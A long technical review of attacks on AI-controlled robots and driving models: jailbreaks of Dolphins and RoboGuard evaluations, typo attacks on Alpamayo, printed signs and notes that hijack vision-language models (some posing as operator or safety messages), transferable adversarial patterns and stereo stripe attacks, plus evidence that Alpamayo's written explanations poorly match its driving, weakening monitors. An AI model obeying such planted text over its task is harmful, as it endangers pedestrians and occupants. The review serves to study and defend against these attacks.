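The perfect score on safe tasks also depends on the choice of tasks. The indoor tasks included inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a lost computer, and none required the robot to approach a person. In both detailed examples in the paper, the constraint model applied the rule against harm by forbidding places where people were, so a delivery robot with the same constraints could not hand anyone a parcel.

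The researchers also tested a disaster-response robot that had to check on injured people, and it completed its safe tasks. For that test, they replaced the rules on privacy and on harming people with one against obstructing first responders, and kept the rule on hazardous areas. Being able to change the rules this easily is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that RoboGuard can let a robot approach people while preventing it from hitting them.

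### Dependence on the map

RoboGuard can only protect people who are on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as their method's first limitation, and say that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures. If the camera misses a person, or the software labels them as a coat stand, the constraint model has no basis for a rule that keeps the robot away from them, and the automaton will accept a plan that endangers them.

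*RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots through their sensors, suggests how much planners rely on such descriptions. False LiDAR readings, passed to a language-model planner as a description of its surroundings, misled it in every trial. One false description placed obstacles in seven of eight directions, and the planner behaved as if it were boxed in although the way ahead was clear. The experiment did not test RoboGuard, but RoboGuard's constraint model also relies on a description derived from the sensors.

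The map may also be a way around the shielding. When the Jackal inspects an object, a vision model can add a written description to the map. If the constraint model reads those descriptions, text from the robot's surroundings can reach it, even though the user's text can't. A cautious design would give the constraint model only the type and location of each object.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to do without a prepared map. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system in which a vision-language model uses camera images to name areas to avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. Software marks these areas on a grid and limits the robot's motion rather than its plan. In simulation, CORE kept the robot safe in 93 percent of trials in which its goal would have led it somewhere unsafe.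 Ordinary obstacle avoidance failed in all of these trials because it does not detect areas that are unsafe but physically clear, such as the gap between two traffic cones.

CORE did less well on a real robot dog, Boston Dynamics' Spot, where it handled 87 percent of safe and unsafe tasks correctly. Most failures came from missing an object or marking a hazard in the wrong place. In a separate test, the vision-language model took about four seconds per image. CORE doesn't need a map made in advance, but it still has to detect hazards correctly and early enough.

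### Tests by other researchers

No outside group seems to have repeated the Jackal experiment. Two groups tested RoboGuard in other settings in 2026, and both found much weaker protection.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails in a household simulator. The tests included 300 harmful tasks, such as causing fires, electric shocks and poisoning, each disguised by five jailbreak methods. Another 300 safe tasks measured how often the guardrails interfered with harmless requests. With a GPT-4o planner and no guardrail, 47.7 percent of the attacks led to the harmful outcome. RoboGuard halved this to 23.9 percent. For RoboPAIR attacks alone, the rate fell from 49.7 to 29.4 percent, a much smaller reduction than in the Penn tests.

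The type of robot probably explains part of the gap. RoboGuard's rules and map suit a machine that drives around and looks at things. A household robot can start a fire without going anywhere forbidden, and preventing that requires constraints on how it combines objects.

Wang and colleagues also report that 82 percent of attacks bypassed RoboGuard, meaning that the guardrail never intervened. That figure is hard to reconcile with the fall in harm. By intervening in only 18 percent of cases, RoboGuard could have lowered the harm rate by at most 18 percentage points, but the rate fell by 24. Wang and colleagues credit the fall to RoboGuard making the planner try again after a rejection. Perhaps they counted an attack as a bypass whenever a later plan passed, even if RoboGuard had rejected an earlier one. The rate of harmful outcomes is the better measure of protection, however they counted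 bypasses.

The comparison with other guardrails is more informative. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, as the planner. The table includes the trained classifiers Llama Guard and EMBGuard in the versions that read only the user's text.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm, GPT-4o planner | Harm, DeepSeek planner | Safe tasks wrongly blocked, DeepSeek planner |
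|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | request | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | request | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | request | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes how a vision-language model examines each action just before the robot performs it, considering what the robot has already done and what might happen next. But the system also blocked most safe tasks, including 91 percent of those planned by GPT-4o, which is more than any owner would accept.

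Llama Guard, a filter adapted from chatbots, allowed less harm than RoboGuard, blocked no more safe tasks and took well under a second. RoboGuard's own processing took about 7.6 seconds per task. With RoboGuard, the GPT-4o robot took 2.8 times as long overall, and the DeepSeek robot took 15 times as long. Ravichandran and colleagues had argued that RoboGuard was efficient enough to run continuously because it needs only one query to a language model, while generating an attack takes 15. That comparison overstates RoboGuard's advantage, because an attacker can reuse a request that works, while the guardrail has to keep up with a changing map.

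Checking the robot's plan should work better than filtering the request when an attacker rewrites the request in innocent words, but the evidence is mixed. With the GPT-4o planner, these attacks caused harm in 24.8 percent of trials with Llama Guard, which filters requests, and in 15.8 percent with RoboGuard, which checks plans. With DeepSeek, both rates were about 20 percent.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that RoboGuard did not help against requests reworded to sound harmless. The study tested RoboGuard on six sets of images, using Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots. The reworded requests succeeded exactly as often with RoboGuard as without it on all six sets, and 99 percent of the time on one of them. RoboGuard did reduce RoboPAIR's success rate, from 81 to 31 percent on one set and from 70 to 46 percent on a set of driving scenes.

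Yeke and colleagues explain that words such as "boiling" or "violently" can disappear when RoboGuard turns a request into a list of function calls. This is a weakness of checking plans, because if a robot's "go to" function has no speed setting, driving gently to a person and ramming them look identical in the plan.

Their test is a poor match for RoboGuard in other ways. Each scene was a single picture, so the researchers had to supply the map and rules as best they could. They also told the model to answer only whether it would accept a request, so RoboGuard had no robot plan to check in the usual sense. The results are weak evidence of how well RoboGuard protects a Jackal, but they suggest that adapting it to another robot takes considerable work. A safety instruction added to the model's prompt performed about as well as RoboGuard overall.

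### Safe plans that nobody authorised

Even perfect constraints would not stop every attack. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) concerns plans that follow every safety rule but that nobody with the right authority has requested. For example, a stranger might send a delivery robot to the wrong office without endangering anyone. AuthGuard-R rejected every unauthorised action in a small set of live experiments. Its developers have not yet fully compared it with RoboGuard.

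RoboGuard also does nothing about events between checks. A place that was empty when the automaton accepted a plan may be occupied by the time the robot arrives. A person walking at normal speed covers about ten metres in the 7.6 seconds that RoboGuard needed per task in the household tests. The Jackal's conventional navigation software, which its planner cannot control, has to deal with anyone who steps in front of the robot.

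*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this division of labour a general principle. It classes RoboGuard as a defence that checks decisions, and argues that such defences can't guarantee physical safety while a robot is moving. A filter on the robot's motion can react quickly enough to prevent a collision, but it can't detect that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous. The paper therefore proposes one gate that screens plans and another that screens motor commands.

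## NVIDIA's Dolphins and Alpamayo: driving models anyone can download

RoboGuard could check the Jackal's plans because each plan was a short list of known commands. The output of driving models is harder to check. NVIDIA has published the weights of Dolphins, which writes driving plans in ordinary prose, and Alpamayo, which outputs a path for the car along with a written reason. Anyone can download these models and search them for weaknesses to exploit or repair.

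### Dolphins in 2024

Robey and colleagues gave Dolphins seven clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. For each clip, they asked it to plan a dangerous action: hit a bus, a barrier or the pedestrians in a crosswalk, drive off a bridge or into a fenced construction zone, or accelerate through a stop sign or a red light.

Plain requests worked in 5 of 35 trials. The model agreed to run the stop sign all five times and always refused the other six actions. RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for rewordings, worked in all 35 trials, usually at its first attempt. A reworded follow-up also worked every time, and a fixed template worked in 33 trials.

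A trial counted as a success if Dolphins produced a written plan. No vehicle moved in any of the trials. The published plan for the crosswalk is a few sentences about approaching at high speed and hitting the pedestrians, with no steering angles or coordinates. The trials show that Dolphins's refusals were easy to get around, but don't measure the risk of a crash.

Robey and colleagues class the test as white-box because the weights are public, but RoboPAIR only sent prompts and read the responses, as it would with a closed model. The public weights helped mainly by letting the researchers query the model as often as they liked.

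### What NVIDIA publishes, and for whom

Alpamayo is a family of models that has grown quickly.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Where NVIDIA expects it to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | December 2025 | 10 billion | data centre |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | data centre |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | data centre |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | about 2 billion | car |

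NVIDIA originally released the first Alpamayo model for non-commercial use by researchers and developers, according to the model's description page, *Alpamayo 1* (2025). In August 2026, NVIDIA put the whole family under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation. Companies may now adapt the models, sell products based on them and distribute modified versions.

The models available in August had a commercial licence but were not ready to drive cars. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet from that month, describes them as "teacher models". Developers use them to train smaller models, a process called distillation, and put the smaller models in cars. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled versions in late 2026 or early 2027.

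Alpamayo 2 Edge has brought the published models closer to use in real cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents it as able to run on a car's own computer and turn camera images into a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 2.5 metres in that time.

Companies are still cautious about giving these models control. The Swedish truck company Einride will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode", in which the model makes decisions but does not steer, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks* (October 2026). Einride plans a road evaluation for the second half of 2027.

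NVIDIA also publishes code, a driving simulator called AlpaSim and 1,700 hours of recorded driving. It keeps the full training data private, including about 80,000 hours of video for each of the first two models.

### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo 1 receives four recent images from each of four cameras, a record of the car's movement and a text prompt. A language model first writes a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. It might write that the car should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

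A second network, the action expert, then produces the path as 64 points, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the path is about 90 metres long.

The action expert starts with random noise and gradually turns it into driving actions. *a* stands for the accelerations and curves of a recorded drive, and *ε* for random noise. During training, the network receives mixtures of the two,

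zₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta,

where *t* runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded drive. It learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the drive. When the model is in use, the action expert follows the learned direction from fresh noise, so the same scene can produce slightly different paths.

The path doesn't have to follow the written explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the action expert draws on everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's movement, the prompt and the explanation. It can therefore respond to a pedestrian in the images even if the explanation doesn't mention one, and it can also produce a path that doesn't follow a correct explanation.

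### ReasonBreak: damaged text, worse driving

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested whether small errors in the text prompt could disturb Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and altered characters, but kept the meaning recognisable and left the camera images alone. Their attacker has black-box access.

The researchers ran two kinds of test. In the first, they tried up to 100 damaged versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. In this test, the model's path had no effect on what happened next.

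The second test used 50 simulated drives in AlpaSim, where the model's path did move the car and so changed what the car's cameras showed next. At each step, the researchers damaged the text once at random and could not pick the most harmful version.

They measured the extra error that the damaged text caused,

e = d(damaged, recorded) − d(clean, recorded),

where *d* is the distance from the recorded drive. This subtraction keeps the model's ordinary driving errors from counting as successful attacks. In the simulated drives, the extra error had to stay above a threshold for at least four steps in a row.

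| Effect of damaged text | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded scenes, up to 100 tries** | | |
| Explanation changed in meaning | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Explanation at least doubled in length | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No explanation | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Path error at least 1 m larger | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| **Simulated drives, one random change per step** | | |
| Car more than 0.5 m further off | 72% | 48% |
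| Car more than 1 m further off | 58% | 34% |
| Car more than 3 m further off | 32% | 20% |

The most quoted figure, 72 percent, depends on a low threshold. The researchers compared the car's position with its recorded position at the same moment, so a car in the right lane but slightly late also counts as off course. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers half a metre in about 0.04 seconds. The 3-metre results are better evidence of danger, and 16 of 50 drives is still a lot for random typing errors.

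Explanations also changed in 48 to 62 percent of the simulated drives for Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44 percent for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the explanation the researchers examined. However, an appendix gives 78 to 90 percent for Alpamayo 1 in what seem to be the same settings. The figures for the path are consistent throughout.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured danger separately from attack success. In the recorded scenes where an attack on the path succeeded, the share of paths that led to a collision rose from about 10 to 16 percent for Alpamayo 1, and from 0 to 11 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The increase for Alpamayo 1.5 amounts to roughly two scenes, because attacks on its path succeeded in only about 22. The shortest time to a collision fell by 0.13 to 0.15 seconds.

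In the simulated drives, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added three or four collisions. Results for Alpamayo 1.5 are harder to interpret because it often left the road even with clean text, and damaged text sometimes reduced these incidents. When either model left the road or entered the wrong lane, it did so about 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average with damaged text.

Alpamayo's output varies by chance, so some of the attack's successes may come from that variation. Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not seem to report what happens if someone submits the same clean text 100 times and keeps the worst result. Chance can't explain all of them, because heavier damage to the text raised the success rate against Alpamayo 1's path from 25 to 39 percent. Longer prompts also made the attack more effective.

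### An attacker who cannot choose the destination

The attack on Alpamayo gives the attacker less control than a jailbreak would. In these tests, an attacker could make the car drive worse but could not direct it at a particular person. Malicious instructions in clean text changed the model's explanation little and did not increase the path error. When the text was damaged, malicious and neutral instructions had about the same effect.

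It is also unclear how an attacker would get damaged text into a real car. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Alpamayo 1 by default uses a fixed prompt that tells it to act as a driving assistant and to produce its reasoning and then a path. A programmer writes this text once, and passengers don't need to be able to change it. An attacker who can alter it inside the car's software may be able to cause more harm than misspelled text would.

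Speech recognition, which Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest could introduce such errors, usually produces real words, even when they are wrong, and seldom random capitals or scrambled letters. Navigation commands, which Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts, are a more plausible route because they change during a drive. In the recorded scenes, attacks on the path succeeded 12.4 percent of the time when they damaged these commands, about as often as when they damaged the main prompt.

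As a defence, the researchers wrote a simple program that removes odd characters and corrects words using a small vocabulary. It cut the rate at which attacks changed explanations from 83.6 to 42.8 percent. They did not test it against an attacker who knows about it or who uses correctly spelled words to mislead the model.

A car's software could avoid most of this problem by never passing outside text to the driving model. It could store the fixed prompt where passengers and apps can't edit it, match each spoken request to a short list of permitted commands, and send the model a command written by the software instead of the passenger's words. This would also stop passengers from adding their own instructions, but it would not help against text on road signs, which reaches the model through the cameras.

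### The explanation as a warning

NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's explanations as a safety feature. The company says they help developers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, and they feed into its safety checks. It would be useful if a monitor in the car could also read them and intervene before a bad manoeuvre.

The evidence for using the model's explanations to monitor its driving is poor. In ReasonBreak's recorded scenes, changes in the explanation were only weakly related to changes in the path. The explanation could change while the car kept to a similar path, so a monitor that read only the text would raise false alarms. It would also miss danger, because the path could go badly wrong while the explanation hardly changed.

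The mismatch also occurs without an attack. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) looked at scenes in which a model's text output described a planned move to the left or right, and checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and set of scenes | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|
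| Alpamayo 1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 |
| AutoVLA, same source of scenes as Alpamayo | 66 of 74 |
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 187 of 202 |

For the Alpamayo models, the result was about as good as chance. A monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch would have raised one in 84 of Alpamayo 1.5's 155 scenes, even though nobody was attacking the model.

This test is probably too harsh on Alpamayo. The model's explanations often describe small movements, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. If the road bends left, a car can nudge right and still be to the left of where it started several seconds later. Measuring the path relative to the lane would be fairer.

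Manalu and colleagues also rewrote the explanations to see whether the path would change. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's explanation shifted the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras shifted it by 3.28 metres. The explanation therefore influences the path somewhat, but much less than the images do. Reversing the decision still moved the end of the path by about 2 metres, which could matter on a narrow road.

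AutoVLA, another open driving model, shows that an explanation can be informative without controlling the path. The direction it stated was usually right, but replacing its stated decision with one from another scene barely changed where it drove. A monitor needs only an accurate description of the path, so AutoVLA's text might be useful to one in ordinary driving, though it may not stay accurate during an attack.

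Alpamayo's explanations seem more useful for checking what the model has detected. When Manalu and colleagues removed an important object from the images, none of the new explanations described it as still there. This supports part of NVIDIA's case for using explanations to investigate failures, when an engineer has time to compare them with the video.

Alpamayo 2 Edge, the newest model, writes an explanation only when needed, which saves time during routine driving. This creates another problem for a monitor in the car, which cannot treat a missing explanation as a sign of trouble. A safer monitor would check the model's path against the road and nearby objects, as the rule-based system that NVIDIA pairs with a learned driver can do.

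### Transfer between models

Rehearsing an attack on a downloaded model helps an attacker only if the attack also works on the model in the target car. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, using Dolphins and two other open driving models, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In a driving simulator, they placed a printed pattern on a bus shelter near a crosswalk. They optimised each pattern on one model, using about 6,000 queries, then tried it on all three.

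| Pattern optimised on | Success on Dolphins | Success on OmniDrive | Success on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The patterns worked 58 to 72 percent of the time on models they were not made for, and 62 to 74 percent of the time in a second scenario with a billboard beside a highway. So an attacker would not need to know which of these models a car used.

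Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as the success on the new model divided by the success on the original one:

T = success on new model / success on original model.

The researchers report a rate of 0.85 for the LeapVAD pattern on OmniDrive, but their formula gives 72.1 / 71.7, or about 1.01, which means the pattern was no less effective when they moved it to a different model.

The correction matters because Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to similar visual encoders and think OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it from transferred attacks. The LeapVAD result is evidence against the second claim. Shared encoders are still a plausible cause of transfer in general, since Li and colleagues note that developers usually leave a pretrained encoder unchanged or adjust it only lightly, but three models are too few to establish whether they are the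 cause.

Combining several models' predictions reduced the attacks' success rate by only 8 to 15 percentage points, and the attacks still worked 58 to 64 percent of the time.

These figures describe unsafe recommendations in text, as with Dolphins in 2024. Each combination had only five simulated runs per scenario, and the study did not include Alpamayo or a production car. A model distilled from Alpamayo might inherit weaknesses from it, because it learns to imitate Alpamayo's output, but the training could also remove some of them.

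### Who gains from open weights

Open weights let an attacker work in private and make unlimited attempts. Alpamayo 1 runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a home computer. A company that offers a closed model over the internet can limit requests and may notice someone sending 6,000 variations of the same image. NVIDIA can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, and attackers can use AlpaSim to rehearse attacks over whole simulated drives.

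Keeping the model private would not remove these weaknesses. RoboPAIR and ReasonBreak required only sending requests to a model and reading its answers, and the patterns made by Fernandez and colleagues also worked on other models. Secrecy helps somewhat by making an attack slower and riskier to prepare, but it is a poor substitute for designing the car to stay safe when its model fails.

Open weights let defenders run some tests that a closed service wouldn't allow. Manalu and colleagues inserted edited explanations into the models, then generated new paths, which requires control over how the model runs. Teymoorianfard and colleagues chose Alpamayo partly because they knew of no other publicly available driving model from industry that combined explanations, paths and tools for repeatable tests. Without this access, outsiders would have had to rely much more on NVIDIA's own account of how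 well the explanations work.

Outside researchers can examine the weights, but they can't search the private training data for the source of a fault or a backdoor. Repairs are also harder to distribute, because NVIDIA can publish a better version but can't update copies that other companies have already modified. Each carmaker would have to retrain and test its own distilled model.

Openness has probably helped defenders more than attackers so far, because researchers have found weaknesses before many cars depend on these models. That advantage will shrink as distilled versions reach the road, because attackers will then have real cars to target and a similar public model to practise on. Carmakers can prepare by testing the published attacks on their own versions, and by adding a separate controller that limits the car's path and works even if the attacker knows every weight in the model.

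## Printed signs and striped patterns: attacks through the camera

A carmaker can keep passengers' words out of a driving model, but the cameras still pick up any text beside the road. An attacker can therefore target the vehicle with a sign, without access to its software, and can target a robot the same way with a striped pattern. Words on a sign can mislead the model that makes the decisions, while repeated stripes can cause errors in the distance measurements that obstacle avoidance may rely on.

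### How CHAI designs a sign

*CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", studies printed signs that a vehicle's model takes as commands (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, 2025). The attacker can't touch the vehicle or see the model's weights, but can send requests to the same model and knows its written task. The paper calls this black-box access, although knowing the model and its task is closer to grey-box access.

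A sign with a plain instruction often fails as an attack. In one street scene with people on the crossing, the model did not follow a sign telling it to go ahead, but it followed a sign with the same wording in different colours.

CHAI automates the search for a sign that works. A language model proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail, much as RoboPAIR does with spoken requests. A second program then tries combinations of phrases and colours. Because an attacker can't know exactly where the camera will be, the search looks for one sign that works in as many pictures of the scene as possible:

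maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ].

Here π is the sign's wording and appearance, g(Iᵢ; π) is picture *i* with the sign added, *p* is the vehicle's written task, *f* is the model, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

The wording on the signs mattered more than the colours. In a drone-landing test with GPT-4o, signs with good wording in plain colours worked 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for signs with poor wording in carefully chosen colours. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.75 percent.

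### Results in pictures, in simulation and on a small car

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded roof. The second uses DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model questions about images from six cameras. The images come from the nuScenes dataset, which also supplied the clips for the Dolphins tests. In the third, a drone searches for a police car, and the attacker puts misleading text on an ordinary car.

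They ran each task with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open-weight model. The table shows the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal when the models were tested on pictures not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
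| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

Press reports give slightly different numbers. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* gives 68.1 percent for landing, which probably comes from an earlier version of the paper; the revised version gives 72.75 percent for the pictures used in the search. The press figure for driving, 81.8 percent, is correct for GPT-4o. The highest reported figure, 95.5 percent for the police-car task, appears in the paper's introduction, but the detailed results reach only 92.5 percent.

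InternVL's results overstate the sign's effect, because the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving pictures even without a sign. The sign added only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think the models differ because GPT-4o is better at reading text. If they are right, improving a robot's ability to read could make it easier to mislead, unless its model also gets better at deciding which text to act on.

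All these results come from still pictures. To test a moving vehicle, the researchers simulated a drone that chose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign, it landed there in 92 percent of runs, even though its view changed throughout the flight.

They also tested printed signs with a small robot car that had another vehicle parked directly in front of it. GPT-4o output a command to drive on in 87.8 percent of cases when the sign was on the parked vehicle, 92.5 percent when it was beside the route, and 4.3 percent when there was no sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54.3, 42.1 and 17.4 percent.

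These figures count the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera. They don't measure how often a car with working obstacle avoidance would have hit the vehicle in front. The printed signs still worked in poor lighting and at odd angles, which is a real advance over editing text into a picture.

Bad weather and other signs may not offer much protection against these attacks. With simulated rain, GPT-4o still chose the crowded roof 72 percent of the time. In one example, it obeyed the attacker's sign even though a real stop sign was in view. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the model can read.

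MotorBox rightly cautions that the study doesn't show that cars on sale today are vulnerable, because their vision systems are more specialised than these general-purpose models. GPT-4o is also now an old model, and the results don't show how its successors would respond.

### Why a model can see pedestrians and still obey the sign

The sign and the vehicle's written task end up in the same language model. Burbano and colleagues write this as

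y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) ),

where f_v processes the image *I*, f_t processes the task *p*, and the language model f_l combines the two into an answer *y*. Nothing in this structure forces the model to treat the task as an order and the sign as part of the scenery. The model has to infer the difference from context.

The model can also recognise a pedestrian and still not brake. In one driving example, before the attacker's sign was in view, GPT-4o chose to brake because of the traffic signal and the people crossing. With the sign in view, it still identified the pedestrians but chose to turn left across their path, explaining that the turn followed the signal. With the robot car, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and warned of a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to drive on.

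The sign gives the model a reason to discount a danger it can still detect. A car that ignored all text would also be dangerous, because a road worker's board may warn of something around the bend. But a careful driver would not let a sign outweigh the sight of people in the road.

Some misleading text makes a false claim rather than giving an order, like the sign about the roof in the simulated landing and the false label in the police-car task. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines how a sticker bearing the name of an object can make a household robot fetch the wrong thing. One program in the robot identifies objects by their appearance, but a second can overrule it when a picture matches a name closely enough, and printed words can produce such a match. The attacker only has to guess what sort of object people will ask for. Telling a model to ignore instructions in its surroundings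 would not stop this attack, because the sticker contains no instruction.

### Ordinary notes and a sorting robot

An attacker may not need an automated search. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) printed 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting, and photographed each in three arrangements of a table where a robot arm was supposed to put a fruit in a blue basket. Without moving the arm, they had each of three models plan its actions ten times for every photograph and each of three versions of the command, for a total of 5,670 trials.

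The notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The greeting never produced that result. Success rates depended heavily on the kind of note. The ranges below cover the three versions of the command.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
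| General label, such as a name for a basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Message posing as the operator, system or a safety notice | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

Making the operator's command more detailed did not protect against the attacks. Notes with new sorting rules worked only when the command had already stated a rule, perhaps because the note then had something to replace. With that version of the command, the attacks' overall success rate against Gemini was 41.2 percent, up from 21.3 percent with the simplest command.

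The 5,670 trials are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would be. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten repeats of the same picture and command add little information. The differences between kinds of note are large enough to hold up despite this, but the overall percentages depend on which 20 notes the researchers wrote.

The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9 percent of the 1,105 successful attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to the note. The models had certainly read it, but the required answer format put the choice of basket before the explanation, so the explanation may have been a justification after the fact. The tests on Alpamayo also showed that a model's stated reason can be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

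Qwen seems to have been better at rejecting notes as well as less likely to mention them. It mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2 percent of the 1,710 failed attacks on it, or about 345 trials, and obeyed in only 90. So it obeyed about a fifth of the notes it mentioned, while Gemini obeyed 58 percent and GPT-4o 77 percent. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the low success rate of attacks on Qwen to inattention and say that it complied whenever it mentioned a note, but their own figures contradict the second claim.

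### Defences against misleading text

Samarakoon and colleagues measured three defences, using the same notes:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second query to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction costs almost nothing but is unreliable. With the most detailed command, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time.

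The second query has the same model check, in a fresh conversation, whether the plan follows the original command. This doubles the number of model calls, and the checker receives the same note as the planner. The remaining failures mostly involved notes written to look like safety notices or messages from someone in authority.

Covering the text worked every time, which is unsurprising because the notes were printed clearly and always in the same place. The researchers did not test notes designed to escape the text detector. None of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task requires no reading. Covering all text would prevent a robot from reading labels to pick the right medicine, and a car from reading stop signs.

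Burbano and colleagues suggest filters, further training and mathematically proven protection against altered parts of an image, but they did not measure how well any of these work. They doubt that accepting instructions only from known people would solve the problem, because a car on a public road may have to follow signs held up by strangers.

A narrower channel might work for cars. A separate program could recognise official road signs and pass each one to the model as a fixed category, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50", with all other text in the image covered. The car would miss a road worker's handwritten board, so it would need another way to handle roadworks, such as slowing down and asking a remote operator. A convincing copy of an official sign could also fool the program, but attackers could no longer feed the model text of their choice.

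### How two cameras measure distance

The attack with stripes exploits stereo vision and doesn't involve words or a language model. In stereo vision, two cameras a known distance apart look at the same scene. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. You can see the same effect by looking at a finger with one eye and then the other.

Suppose the cameras face straight ahead, with the right camera a distance *B* to the right of the left one. A point at distance *Z*, and a distance *X* to the right of the left camera's centre line, appears at the horizontal positions

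x_left = fX / Z and x_right = f(X − B) / Z,

where *f* is the focal length of the cameras, in pixels. Subtracting the second position from the first gives the disparity, d = fB / Z. The distance is therefore

Z = fB / d.

With *f* = 700 pixels and *B* = 0.12 metres, *fB* is 84. If the disparity is 42 pixels, the object is 84 / 42 = 2.0 metres away.

The formula is only as good as the disparity, and to find that the software has to match each point in the left image to the same point in the right one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, warns that repeated patterns make several places look identical. If stripes repeat every 14 pixels, a match that is one stripe off looks as good as the correct one:

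| Match | Disparity | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe off, towards the camera | 56 pixels | 1.5 m |
| Correct | 42 pixels | 2.0 m |
| One stripe off, away from the camera | 28 pixels | 3.0 m |

*DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns),

where *C* measures how badly two points match, *s* is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and *n* is any whole number. The software looks for the disparity with the lowest *C*, but with a repeated pattern there are several.

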